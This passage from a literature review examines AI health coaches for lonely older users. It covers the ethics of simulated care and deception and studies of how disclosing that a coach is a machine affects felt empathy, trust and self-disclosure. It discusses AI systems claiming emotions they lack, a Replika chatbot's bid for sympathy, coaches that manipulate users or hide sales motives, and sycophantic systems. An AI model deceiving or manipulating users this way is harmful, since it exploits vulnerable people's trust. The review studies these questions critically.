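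*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* proposes a similar limit, under which a robot may deceive someone only as far as her well-being requires. That would rule out the coach saying it is worried if a message that claimed no feelings would get her out of the house just as well. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less strict and would excuse a system that pretends to care if the benefit were large enough. On that view, the coach's claim to be worried could be acceptable just because it led her to take more walks.

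*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) sorts deception by what the robot misleads people about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot gives someone a false impression of her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. The coach's worry seems clearly to belong to the superficial type, but Danaher thinks that most cases of this type are not deception at all.

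Danaher's reason is a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can observe another person's love directly, so Danaher's partner has to judge whether he loves her or him by how he behaves. He argues that if behaviour is complete and consistent, facts about brains or biology should not overrule it. On this view, if a robot reliably acts as a caring companion would, people are entitled to treat its care as genuine. The theory is about what counts as good evidence of feelings, and it leaves open what feelings are.

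The theory runs into difficulty with a machine that has learned its behaviour from human examples. A language model trains on text by people who did worry about each other, and its developers can also train it to sound kind. It could easily produce "I worry about you" whether or not anything in it resembled worry, so the sentence is very weak evidence that it does worry. Theatregoers discount an actor's tears for a similar reason, however consistent the performance. Danaher could reply that an actor stops crying when the play ends, while a good enough robot would never break character. But if someone had trained the robot to stay in character, its consistency would be weaker evidence that it cared.

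Danaher's demand for consistency is more useful, and it is stricter for coaches than it first appears. Someone who worried about the widow would notice three days of silence and perhaps ring her daughter. A coach that claims to worry but takes no such action fails his test. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that defenders of robots' emotional displays also require the design to give people proper expectations of what the robot can do.

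Hidden state deception may be the greater danger in health coaching, and telling the widow that her coach is a machine does not prevent it. Under the EMPATHIC business plan, for example, a share of the coach's sales would have paid for its upkeep. A coach that commiserates with her without mentioning the commission hides part of the purpose of its sympathy. Danaher would ask whose motives the signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters.

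Danaher considers such concealment a betrayal when it comes from a robot companion, because the robot has invited the trust people place in friends. He adds that critics who think all bonds with robots are fake cannot easily explain why it would be so bad. But exploiting someone's trust can be wrong even when the bond is fake. If a man marries for money and disappears with the savings, the marriage was a sham, but his wife's trust was real and he wronged her by exploiting it. Danaher also mentions a less contentious basis for loyalty, a lawyer's duty to a client. A similar duty could bind the company behind a health coach without anyone having to decide whether the coach is the widow's friend.

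### Can a relationship run one way?

In Monti and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe (2022) argues that social robots deceive people by leading them to believe that the robots can reciprocate and deserve reciprocity from them. Monti and colleagues extend this argument to chatbots. They think a system risks dehumanising its users when it invites or demands attention and emotion that it cannot return.

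Users who know that their coach is a machine might still believe that it cares about them, or that they owe it something in return. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches for older adults, relays a concern that some users may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home. After a researcher pointed out its mistakes, a Replika chatbot wrote in its diary that it sometimes got things wrong, but that other people forget things too. The researcher read this as a bid for sympathy.

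Sparrow and Sparrow suggest that people find relationships absorbing partly because the other party has needs of its own, often inconvenient ones. Designers therefore have a reason to make a machine seem needy, and some robot pets sulk when their owners neglect them. But part of a robot pet's appeal is that it is less trouble than a real one, and the owner can always turn it off. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that designers can make a robot pet both needy enough to be absorbing and convenient enough to keep that appeal.

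Many good relationships are one-sided. A patient need not ask about her physiotherapist's health, and a reader can love a novelist who has never heard of her. A lack of reciprocity does not by itself make a coach objectionable, but it becomes a problem when the coach asks for something that people owe only to beings with needs. Telling a user who skipped a day "I missed you yesterday" makes such a request. She may well feel guilty even if she can explain exactly why the coach cannot miss her.

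### Does care require feeling?

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather (2022) argue that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles in principle. In their view, a clinician's empathy involves both working out what a patient feels and being moved by the patient, and a system without emotions can do only the first. Better engineering would improve the imitation, but the system still would not be moved. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues take the other side in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They focus on how expressions of empathy make the recipient feel, and point out that a program can offer them without tiring and without the biases that lead people to favour some sufferers over others. They acknowledge serious pitfalls but think such expressions could improve people's lives.

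These authors are partly answering different questions. The coach may fail to share the widow's grief, as Montemayor and colleagues say, and she may benefit from its reply anyway. They do disagree if the benefit depends on her thinking that somebody shares her grief, or if a clinician's feelings contribute something that inference cannot. The second is quite plausible, since a doctor who feels uneasy about a patient may keep asking questions after a checklist would have ended. That is a reason to keep doctors, but it does not show that the coach's sympathy deceives anyone.

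Defenders of simulated care have a good argument from ordinary manners. When a nurse at the end of a double shift says "I'm so sorry" to a bereaved patient while thinking mostly about how tired she is, hardly anyone would call it a lie, because people understand the phrase as a courtesy. The same reasoning applies when an artificial coach uses the phrase, but it doesn't extend to "I worry about you when you stay in". No convention makes that a formality, and a nurse who said it without ever thinking about the patient would be telling a small lie. The nurse also has duties to the patient that back up her courtesy, whatever she feels. A coach's courtesy needs similar backing, which only the company or the clinic can provide.

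Defenders can also point out that at nine in the evening, the widow may have nobody to talk to except the coach. Sparrow and Sparrow object to asking older people whether they would prefer a robot to no carer at all. They say this misrepresents the choice, since a society could pay for more human care. Both points seem right, but they apply to different people. The widow cannot hire nurses for her district, so being alone in the evening is a good reason for her to use the coach. A health service cannot justify the coach in the same way, because it decides how many nurses to employ.

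A supplement can also become a substitute without anyone planning it. In Hung and colleagues' research, someone was always there to guide the residents' sessions with the robots. When the researchers returned to one home after the project to collect Paro, they found that staff had left it with residents unsupervised. Sharkey and Sharkey fear that relatives will visit less because they think a robot is meeting someone's need for company. Telling the widow that her coach is a machine would not correct this belief, because it is her daughter who holds it.

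If the widow is content with her coach, it may seem presumptuous to object on her behalf. Coeckelbergh argues in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* that philosophers who tell happy users that their experience is an illusion are at least as paternalistic as people who hand out robots for the users' own good. Sparrow and Sparrow talk of delusion, but they have a good answer to this objection. They would submit such robots to a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people questions roboticists and critics at length and then votes. They expect the group to reject most of the proposed uses, but they would let its vote decide. Their view therefore allows a coach that well-informed older people want.

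### The user who knows and still responds

The hardest case is a widow who has been told by the clinic that her coach is a program and feels nothing. She believes this, but "I worry about you" still warms her and gets her to put on her coat. Weizenbaum's secretary may have been in a similar position. Monti and colleagues, who all knew how language models work, were also in this position to some extent. One of them still wondered briefly whether the chatbot was being sarcastic, and another whether it was tactfully avoiding the subject of weight, hers or anyone's. They cite decades of research in which people applied social rules to computers, including people who rejected the idea of treating computers as human.

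Sparrow and Sparrow would call the widow's response a delusion, because they count unconscious reactions as delusions. That definition is too broad. Someone who has measured the two equal lines in a familiar optical illusion still sees them as unequal, but she is no longer deceived and would cut a piece of string to the right length. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher quotes, similarly think that humanlike cues in robots trigger emotional reactions directly, without any need for false beliefs.

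A practical test of whether the coach has deceived the widow is to look at what she relies on. If she expects it to notice when she falls, or hurries home so as not to keep it waiting, she is mistaken about something important, even if she would correctly say that it is a machine. If she relies on nothing the coach lacks, it has not deceived her, however warmly she feels towards it. Many users probably fall somewhere in between, and the same user may understand what the coach is clearly in the morning but less clearly on a bad night.

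A coach can treat the widow badly without deceiving her. A supermarket that pumps the smell of baking through its doors tells no lies, but it still manipulates its customers. A coach can manipulate the widow's feelings in a similar way, whether to get her walking or to sell her a theatre ticket, and knowing that it is a machine gives her limited protection. She may also settle for too little. Leineweber and colleagues report a concern that robots only "satisfice" emotional needs, meeting them superficially without really satisfying them. If the coach's company were just good enough to stop her looking for better company, she would lose something even though she had no false beliefs about the coach.

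### If the coach might feel something

These verdicts mostly assume that the coach feels nothing. Sharkey and Sharkey assert this outright about robots, now and for the foreseeable future. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* more cautiously rules out sincerity and affection in robots only for the present. Sparrow and Sparrow defend the assumption by arguing that care requires a frailty that robots do not share with us. They also mention the common intuition that only evolved living things have real emotions, but concede that it may not be philosophically defensible. Danaher does not need the assumption, because he thinks behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of feelings.

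If nobody can be sure whether a health coach has feelings, its claim "I worry about you when you stay in" is unsupported but not known to be false. A company still should not let its coach say it. Danaher cites an account on which reckless disregard for the truth can be a form of deception, and a company shows that disregard when it lets its coach claim to worry without any idea whether it does. A flat "I have no feelings" would be unsupported too. Even if the coach had some feelings, it would never have lost a husband, and if nothing runs between conversations, it could not spend the afternoon worrying, so it could not truthfully claim either.

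This uncertainty would weaken some of the arguments more than others. Matthias could no longer say that "I love you" from a machine is necessarily deceptive, and the obstacle that Montemayor and colleagues describe would depend on a question that nobody could answer. Sparrow and Sparrow grant that if robots became capable of real affection, there would presumably be nothing wrong with substituting them for human company. Under uncertainty, a widow who wants someone to care about her could not know whether the machine did, and the clinic would owe her an honest account of that. If her daughter visited less often as a result, that loss would be just as bad as before. Coeckelbergh would have little to revise, because he asks whether an emotional response suits the situation, and neither would Inzlicht and colleagues, who ask what it does for the recipient.

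The argument from reciprocity would change the most if the coach might have feelings, because the belief that it deserves something in return might then be true. Danaher holds that when people are unsure whom they owe duties to, they should err on the side of including too many. The widow who hurries home to her coach would be less obviously confused, and the company would have to consider what it owed to a coach it could rewrite or switch off.

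## Do people feel less understood when they know the coach is a machine?

The widow may feel less understood once she learns that her coach is a program, and this possibility is part of the case for hiding the truth from her. In recent years psychologists have tried to measure this effect, mostly by asking people to rate a single written reply. People usually find the reply less empathic when they believe a machine wrote it, but the difference tends to be fairly small, and it is larger for some kinds of empathy than for others.

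### Separating the writer from the label

If users feel less understood by a chatbot than by a nurse, the chatbot may have written worse messages, or users may have rated it lower because they knew it was a machine. To separate these explanations, researchers can use the design of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' cooperation game and label replies from both people and a program, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. The label effect is the change in ratings of the same message when users are told that a machine, not a person, wrote it.

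Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, applied this design to medical questions that patients had posted on Reddit. Physicians had answered the questions there, and ChatGPT had answered them for an earlier study. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question with one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were as follows.

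| Who wrote the answer | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers scored 0.35 points lower when they were labelled "chatbot", and the physicians' answers scored 0.25 points lower. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance. The actual writer had a larger effect than the label, as ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. ChatGPT's answers therefore scored higher even when both sets were labelled correctly, although a false label would have raised ChatGPT's score further.

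The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and research assistants who did not know who wrote each answer found the physicians' answers far more hurried than ChatGPT's. A physician with more time might have matched ChatGPT. Ruben and colleagues also kept only participants who correctly recalled which author they had been told about, so the label effect they report applies to people who noticed the label.

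The researchers assigned the labels at random, which matters because a reader's own guess about who wrote a reply may depend on how warm it seems. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish clinicians read newspaper advice on psychological problems and guessed whether an expert or an AI had written each reply. They guessed no better than chance, but for emotional empathy they gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to replies they attributed to an expert and 2.42 to those they attributed to an AI. That gap is several times the size of Ruben and colleagues' label effect, but some of it probably arose because clinicians found a reply warm and concluded that a person had written it.

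### How large is the label effect?

Ruben and colleagues asked people to imagine someone else's illness, but in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a difficult situation of their own. A person or Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat then wrote a reply, and the researchers varied what they told participants about who had written it. Participants rated how heard and understood the reply made them feel, how accurate it was, and how connected they felt to the sender.

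Participants felt more heard by the AI's messages than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed a message came from AI. USC Marshall, the business school where Wakslak works, describes the two effects as similar in size. If so, they would roughly cancel out when messages are labeled truthfully, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people given truthful labels felt equally heard by either source.

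Rubin, Li and colleagues used only AI-written replies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). In their first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute, and received a reply that they believed came from either an AI or another participant. Since the actual source was always an AI, the researchers could attribute a difference in average ratings to the label. Participants who believed that a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic, with a standardised difference of 0.34.

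A standardised difference, often written as *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. It lets researchers compare results from different rating scales. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.34 means that a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

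Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with a total of 6,282 people, and the effect persisted across different language models, reply lengths and delays. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People who suspected that their supposedly human correspondent had used AI also found the replies less empathic.

Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer language model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* and found a somewhat larger effect (*d* = 0.47). Participants who thought an AI had replied rated the reply clearly lower for sharing their feelings and for wanting to help. They also rated it lower for understanding their feelings, but that gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Both groups still found the reply empathic on average.

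Two larger experiments in Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found weaker effects. In the first, 641 people rated advice for someone facing a break-up, and the author label made no significant difference to any rating. Nearly a third of the original participants could not recall what they had been told about the author, and the researchers excluded them. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page and added a picture. The AI label then lowered ratings of emotional empathy, meaning a sense that the author shared the feeling, by 0.21 standard deviations, and ratings of overall quality by 0.26. It still had no significant effect on ratings of how well the author recognised the feeling or how much the author wanted to help.

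The first of these experiments probably shows a small effect rather than none, because every average was slightly lower under the AI label than the human one. The design also gives reason to expect a small effect, because the participants were judging advice to somebody else and the researchers had picked texts that earlier readers thought sounded especially human. For medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a *d* of 0.27 for perceived empathy. An effect of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations seems a fair estimate for people who would otherwise believe that a person was writing to them.

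*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares several notices on a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A plain statement that the system was AI had no measurable effect on how people saw it, compared with no notice. Blunter warnings about sycophancy lowered people's opinions of the system in other respects, but did not make them feel less understood or cared for.

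This is consistent with the other experiments, which compared people who believed they were talking to a machine with people who believed they were talking to a person. The people who saw no notice presumably knew, or guessed, that they were dealing with an AI. Telling the widow that her coach is a program may barely change how understood she feels if she has assumed so from the start, but it may make her feel less understood if she thought Jennifer was a nurse. Disclosure therefore reduces perceived empathy most among the users whom a company would otherwise have misled.

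### Why the meta-analyses answer a different question

Headlines that AI has more empathy than doctors rest on a different kind of study, which compares chatbots' replies to patients with those of health professionals. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings. The two exceptions both concerned dermatology. The reviewers could combine data from 13 of the 15 studies, and the pooled standardised difference was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

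Assuming a bell curve, as before, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues equate the difference to about two points on a ten-point scale. But results varied greatly from study to study. They estimate that about 97% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

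The figure of 0.87 includes no label effect, because the raters did not know who had written the replies in any of the studies except one, which does not mention blinding. The raters had not asked the questions themselves either. They were clinicians, students, members of the public or patients standing in for the original ones, and most scored empathy with a single question. Their ratings can show that people find a machine's replies empathetic when they don't know the source, but not how understood the widow would feel when she knows her coach is a machine and the bereavement is her own.

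Subtracting a label effect of 0.34 from 0.87 does not show that a known machine would still be about half a standard deviation ahead, because the two numbers come from different raters, texts and scales, each with its own spread. Ruben and colleagues measured both effects in the same experiment, so their study gives a better answer for written medical advice.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026), a review of ten studies, reports an even larger pooled difference of 1.02, based on only four studies. Howcroft and colleagues' estimate falls well within its confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because at least two of the four pooled studies are also in the earlier review. One of them is the best-known study, in which clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared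 with 4.6% of physicians' answers. Richter found no randomised trials.

In a commentary on that review, *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026), three physicians object that written ratings leave out most of what empathy requires in practice, such as good timing and responding when a patient's mood changes. They are more worried by one study in the review, in which patients gave high marks to answers that experts had flagged as potentially harmful. A warm reply to the widow could still contain bad advice about her tablets.

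The results also depend on who writes the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human reply and an AI reply to an imagined misfortune, with truthful labels throughout. Participants rated the AI's replies about 0.8 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other writers chosen for their empathy.

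Even so, participants in these experiments chose the human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. *AI-Generated Empathy* reviews this research and describes "two dueling effects and a paradox": people rate AI's words more highly, the AI label lowers those ratings, and people still tend to prefer human empathy. The preference may not be much of a paradox, since plenty of people would rather have a clumsy letter from a friend than a well-written card from a shop. But it means that a high rating for the coach's sympathy is not evidence that the widow would choose the coach over a person.

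### What happens in a conversation?

A coach has to seem understanding over many turns of conversation, and AI's advantage is less clear in that setting. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 155 conversations and found that people rated chatbots as better conversational partners than humans but as less empathic. A chatbot can be fluent, attentive and quick without seeming to care what happened to the person.

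The human and artificial partners said different things, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the words. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate the conversations, and its ratings agreed with those of the users. Unless GPT-4o was simply reacting to signs that one speaker was a chatbot, the chatbot's words were partly responsible for the lower empathy ratings. That would weaken any inference from the single-reply studies that a coach will seem empathic throughout a long conversation.

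*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the label in a conversation. German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. They thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance. Some came from real students, and others from a Google language model writing as invented students.

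Students reported how close they felt to their partner, which is related to feeling understood but not the same. Those who believed their partner was an AI reported an average closeness of 3.72, against 4.17 for those who believed it was human. Closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation with a supposed AI, compared with 1.2 points with a supposed person.

The students also wrote less to a partner they believed was an AI, about 182 words in total, compared with 198. Those who wrote more tended to feel closer, so Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people were less motivated to engage with a machine. The partner's answers were prepared in advance, so a short message could not make the next one worse, as it could with a real coach. If the widow answers "fine" because she sees no point in explaining herself to a program, the coach learns less about her, and its next reply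 may deserve a lower rating. An experiment with fixed replies could miss this effect of disclosure.

Interviews suggest that users can still value a chatbot's understanding when they know it is a machine. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), 21 American chatbot users described empathy as understanding, resonating with a feeling, caring, expressing this, and helping. Most thought that resonating and caring were essential to human empathy and that AI did neither. They still valued its detailed understanding of their circumstances and its help, enough to confide things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

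So these users felt understood in a narrower sense, without convincing themselves that the chatbot cared, and they valued that. We can't tell from the interviews how common this is, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot.

### Why would the same words seem less empathic?

There are three possible reasons why people feel less understood when they know a reply came from a machine. A friend who listens to a widow gives up part of an evening, while the machine gives up nothing. The machine has also never lost a husband, or anything else. And it does not choose to care about her in particular, since it would answer anyone who typed the same sentence. These explanations have different consequences for a health coach. Its developer might be able to show that a team had worked hard on the replies, but could not honestly claim that the coach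 had been bereaved.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' first two studies thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, even though they knew which were which, so it is hard to argue that people rate machines lower simply because they see no effort. But participants may have been judging how much work a reply seemed to contain rather than how hard the sender had worked. In the second study, perceived effort was also associated with a larger increase in perceived empathy for human replies than for AI ones, so people may give less weight to effort when it comes from a machine.

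The case for shared experience is stronger, because several experiments found the clearest loss when a reply claimed to share a feeling. We would expect this, because the widow can tell from the words alone whether the coach has understood that her walks lost their point when her husband died, but whether she accepts "I know how that feels" depends on what she believes about the speaker. The evidence about caring is less consistent. Zhao found a clear loss in the apparent wish to help, while Festor and colleagues did not.

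However, a lack of human experience cannot be the whole explanation. In their study of digital medical advice, Reis, Reis and Kunde told another group that a doctor had written the advice with the help of AI. These readers found it no more empathic than advice attributed to AI alone, even though a doctor could have experienced something similar or chosen to care. They may have wondered whether the doctor meant the words, or assumed that using AI had saved the doctor the trouble of thinking about the patient. Rubin and colleagues' finding about suspected AI help fits this, but Zhao's smaller study did not clearly reproduce it.

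Some of the label effect may have little to do with empathy, because people may think less of anything a machine has written. In the same study of medical advice, the AI label also lowered ratings of reliability, and Ruben and colleagues found that it lowered ratings of quality and liking. But the label made no difference to how comprehensible readers found the medical advice.

Better tests would change one belief at a time. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* mentions an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Everyone knew the source was a machine, so only its supposed motive varied. Researchers could isolate the effect of experience by attributing the same condolence to a widow and to someone who had never lost a partner. They could isolate choice by saying that the sender had volunteered to reply or that a supervisor had assigned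 the task. If readers reacted to a person assigned to reply much as they do to a machine, lack of choice would be a good explanation for their reaction to machines.

### How far do the findings apply to older, regular users?

Very little of this evidence comes from people of the widow's age. Kleinert and colleagues recruited students aged 18 to 35. The average age was 28 in Rubin and colleagues' first study and about 37 in Festor and colleagues' experiments. Ruben and colleagues' participants averaged 42, though the oldest was 85. Nearly all of the participants had signed up for studies online, so even the older ones were probably more at ease with computers than many users of a health coach.

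Festor and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on people's ratings overall, but older participants could still have reacted more strongly to the label than younger ones. Zhao's participants, whose median age was 46.5, were older than Rubin and colleagues' and showed a somewhat larger label effect, but she also used a different language model and a much smaller sample. The label could plausibly matter more or less to older people. Many of the older people in the EMPATHIC trials were frightened by the idea of a virtual agent, so they might react worse to a label. Someone who is alone most evenings might care less about who is answering. Festor and colleagues warn that people in acute need of empathy may respond differently from their volunteers.

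Repeated use is an even larger gap in the evidence, since these experiments mostly measured reactions to single replies, and the longest exchange lasted 15 minutes. Over several months, the widow might stop thinking about her coach being a machine, and the label effect would fade. Or she might notice that it consoles her with the same phrases every Sunday and feel less understood than she did at the start. Cao and colleagues say other researchers have observed this kind of repetition in chatbots.

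An ethics board would probably refuse a direct test of the label's effect, because researchers would have to deceive some participants for months. Researchers could instead openly assign older people to a human or an artificial coach and ask them every few weeks how understood they felt. This study couldn't separate the effect of the label from that of the coach's writing, but a health service choosing between a human coach and a disclosed artificial one would mainly need to know the combined effect.

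## Does disclosure change trust, openness and health behaviour?

Users who feel slightly less understood once they know their coach is a program may still trust its advice, confide in it and act on its recommendations, or they may not. People tend to trust health advice a little less when they think a machine gave it. Some people confide more when they think they are talking to a machine, and others confide less. It is still largely unknown how disclosure affects health behaviour, such as how much people walk.

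### Trust in the advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde tested how the author label affected perceived reliability as well as felt empathy. Across two experiments, 2,280 people read short exchanges about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone saw the same text, and only the stated author varied: a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. In the first experiment, readers who thought an AI had written the advice rated it 0.28 standard deviations less reliable than readers who thought a doctor had, and the drop was 0.29 when the label named both a doctor and an AI.

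In the second experiment, 1,230 people chosen to resemble the British population were also asked how willing they would be to follow the advice. Each of the two AI labels lowered their willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so when the platform offered doctors, 19% when it offered an AI and 23% when it offered both, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Saving a link is a very small commitment, so this isn't strong evidence that people would use the AI, but it was the study's only measure of behaviour.

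ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them, so the joint label was the accurate one. Participants trusted answers with that label no more than answers labelled "AI" alone. A company may therefore gain little trust by telling users that clinicians carefully check what its coach says.

*Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* reports that adding a dermatologist's advice to an AI's assessment of a skin problem increased people's trust, which made them more inclined to act on the advice, particularly if the assessment was high-risk or they were already worried. This is more encouraging than the result of Reis and colleagues' second experiment, and the difference is hard to explain because the joint label there also meant that a doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answer. Perhaps a doctor's involvement matters more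 to people when the problem could be cancer, which would fit the stronger effect for high-risk assessments.

In a newer experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults saw advice to fictional patients labelled as coming from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, the average credibility of the advice was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Advice that fitted common sense, such as eating less saturated fat to lower cholesterol, scored 3.46. Advice that was accurate but surprising, such as that full-fat dairy is fine for someone who cuts down on carbohydrates, scored 3.12. The label therefore mattered about as much as whether the advice fitted common sense. It had no larger effect on advice about chest pain than on advice about diet.

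Calling the program a nurse did not make its advice more credible than ChatGPT's. However, participants who were sceptical of doctors and confident in their own judgement tended to find the AI nurse more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), but it suggests that a few users might find a machine label reassuring. Older participants rated all the sources slightly more favourably, but Landrum and colleagues did not report whether the label mattered more to them.

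Whether lower trust is bad depends on the advice. Both experiments used advice that their designers considered medically sound, so readers who discounted it because of the label were making a mistake. But one argument for disclosure is that users should be able to doubt a machine when it is wrong, for example about a drug interaction. To test that, researchers would have to include some bad advice and see whether the label helps people spot it or just makes them more doubtful of all advice.

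### Human coaches disguised as an AI

Reading one answer is also very different from working with a coach. Barger (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, tested whether people form a weaker working alliance with a coach they believe to be an AI. In this Wizard of Oz trial, every participant had a human coach, but half thought theirs was an AI.

The participants were 52 graduate students at a private American university, nearly all in their twenties and thirties. All had received leadership coaching before. Each chose a personal goal and had one 60-minute session on Zoom with one of five experienced professional coaches. The session followed a model called CLEAR (contract, listen, explore, action, review), which is similar to GROW. In their sessions, 26 students saw the real coach. The other 26 had received an email saying that their coach would be an AI, and saw an animated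 avatar made to resemble the real coach. The avatar copied the coach's facial expressions and spoke in the coach's voice, which software made slightly robotic.

The coaches did not know which kind of session they were giving, although in four sessions they thought they had worked it out, mostly near the end. This was a sensible precaution, because a coach who knew she was playing a machine might have become stiffer or tried harder.

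Right after the session, students rated the alliance on a 12-item version of the Working Alliance Inventory, which has a maximum score of 84. Students with an openly human coach gave an average of 74.5, and students with a supposed AI gave 72.7. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.48). Answers to further questions showed that the deception had largely worked.

This study is too small to show that people bond equally well with an AI coach. Barger had calculated that reliably detecting a medium-sized difference would take 102 participants, about twice as many as took part. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in favour of the supposed AI to about 7 points in favour of the human. The observed gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, at the low end of the label effects on felt empathy. If the true effect on the alliance were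 0.34, as Rubin and colleagues found for felt empathy, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

To show that two coaches are equivalent, a researcher has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 3 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The interval here would not fit within a 3-point margin. High scores in both groups may also have hidden a difference, since students who volunteer for more coaching probably like most coaches.

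An advantage of the disguise is that the supposed AI coached as well as an expert, so if students had bonded less with it, clumsy replies would not have been the reason. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of the label, because the supposed AI also had a cartoonish face and an odd voice. One student said that long pauses reminded her that she was talking to "a bot of some sorts". If she had been able to see a person, she might have assumed that they were pausing to think.

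The trial also did not directly test how well real AI programs coach. Barger used people because no AI could yet do the whole job of a human coach. The sessions took place in spring 2023, and language models have since improved enough that researchers could now repeat the trial with one.

In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) did use a real language model, and for much longer. In a six-month trial, they randomly assigned 280 people to exercise alone, with a human partner or with an artificial one. Human partners gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, while artificial partners encouraged them more steadily and formed more reliable working alliances. The partners differed in more than their label, though. Human exercise partners get busy or lose interest, so the artificial partners' advantage may have come from being consistently available.

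After collecting all the data, Barger emailed the students a letter explaining the deception and the reasons for it. A university ethics board had approved the study, and counsellors were available to participants throughout. One student, whom the paper calls Ling, had said in an interview that she felt more comfortable raising very sensitive topics with her coach than with humans, because "he's an AI and he will not be so judgmental". A person had heard everything she said, so the letter may still have been awkward for her to read.

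### What people confide

Ling's explanation matches an earlier finding by Lucas and colleagues (2014). According to Barger's summary, people in their clinical interviews confided more in an animated interviewer, and felt less judged, if they believed it was automated than if they believed a person was operating it. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* adds that people in such studies showed their emotions more intensely when they thought they were talking to a machine, and that raters judged them more willing to confide. If this holds for health coaching, telling the widow that her coach is a program could make her more open with it.

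*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban, Pacheco and Cross, 2025) reports an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Dolan (2025) describes it for the news site PsyPost in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Each of 22 adults had two text conversations about subjects such as health, work, social life and personal goals, one with "Chatbot D12" and the other with "Sam", supposedly a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot following the same script. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt that they had told Sam more, and found the conversation more comforting, but they did not trust Sam significantly more.

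Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban told Dolan that the introduction must therefore have changed how people responded, whatever they believed. That is possible, but participants who met both "Sam" and "D12" could probably guess what the experiment was about, and Dolan notes that they may have responded as they thought the researchers expected. With 22 participants, even a few people doing this could have affected the results.

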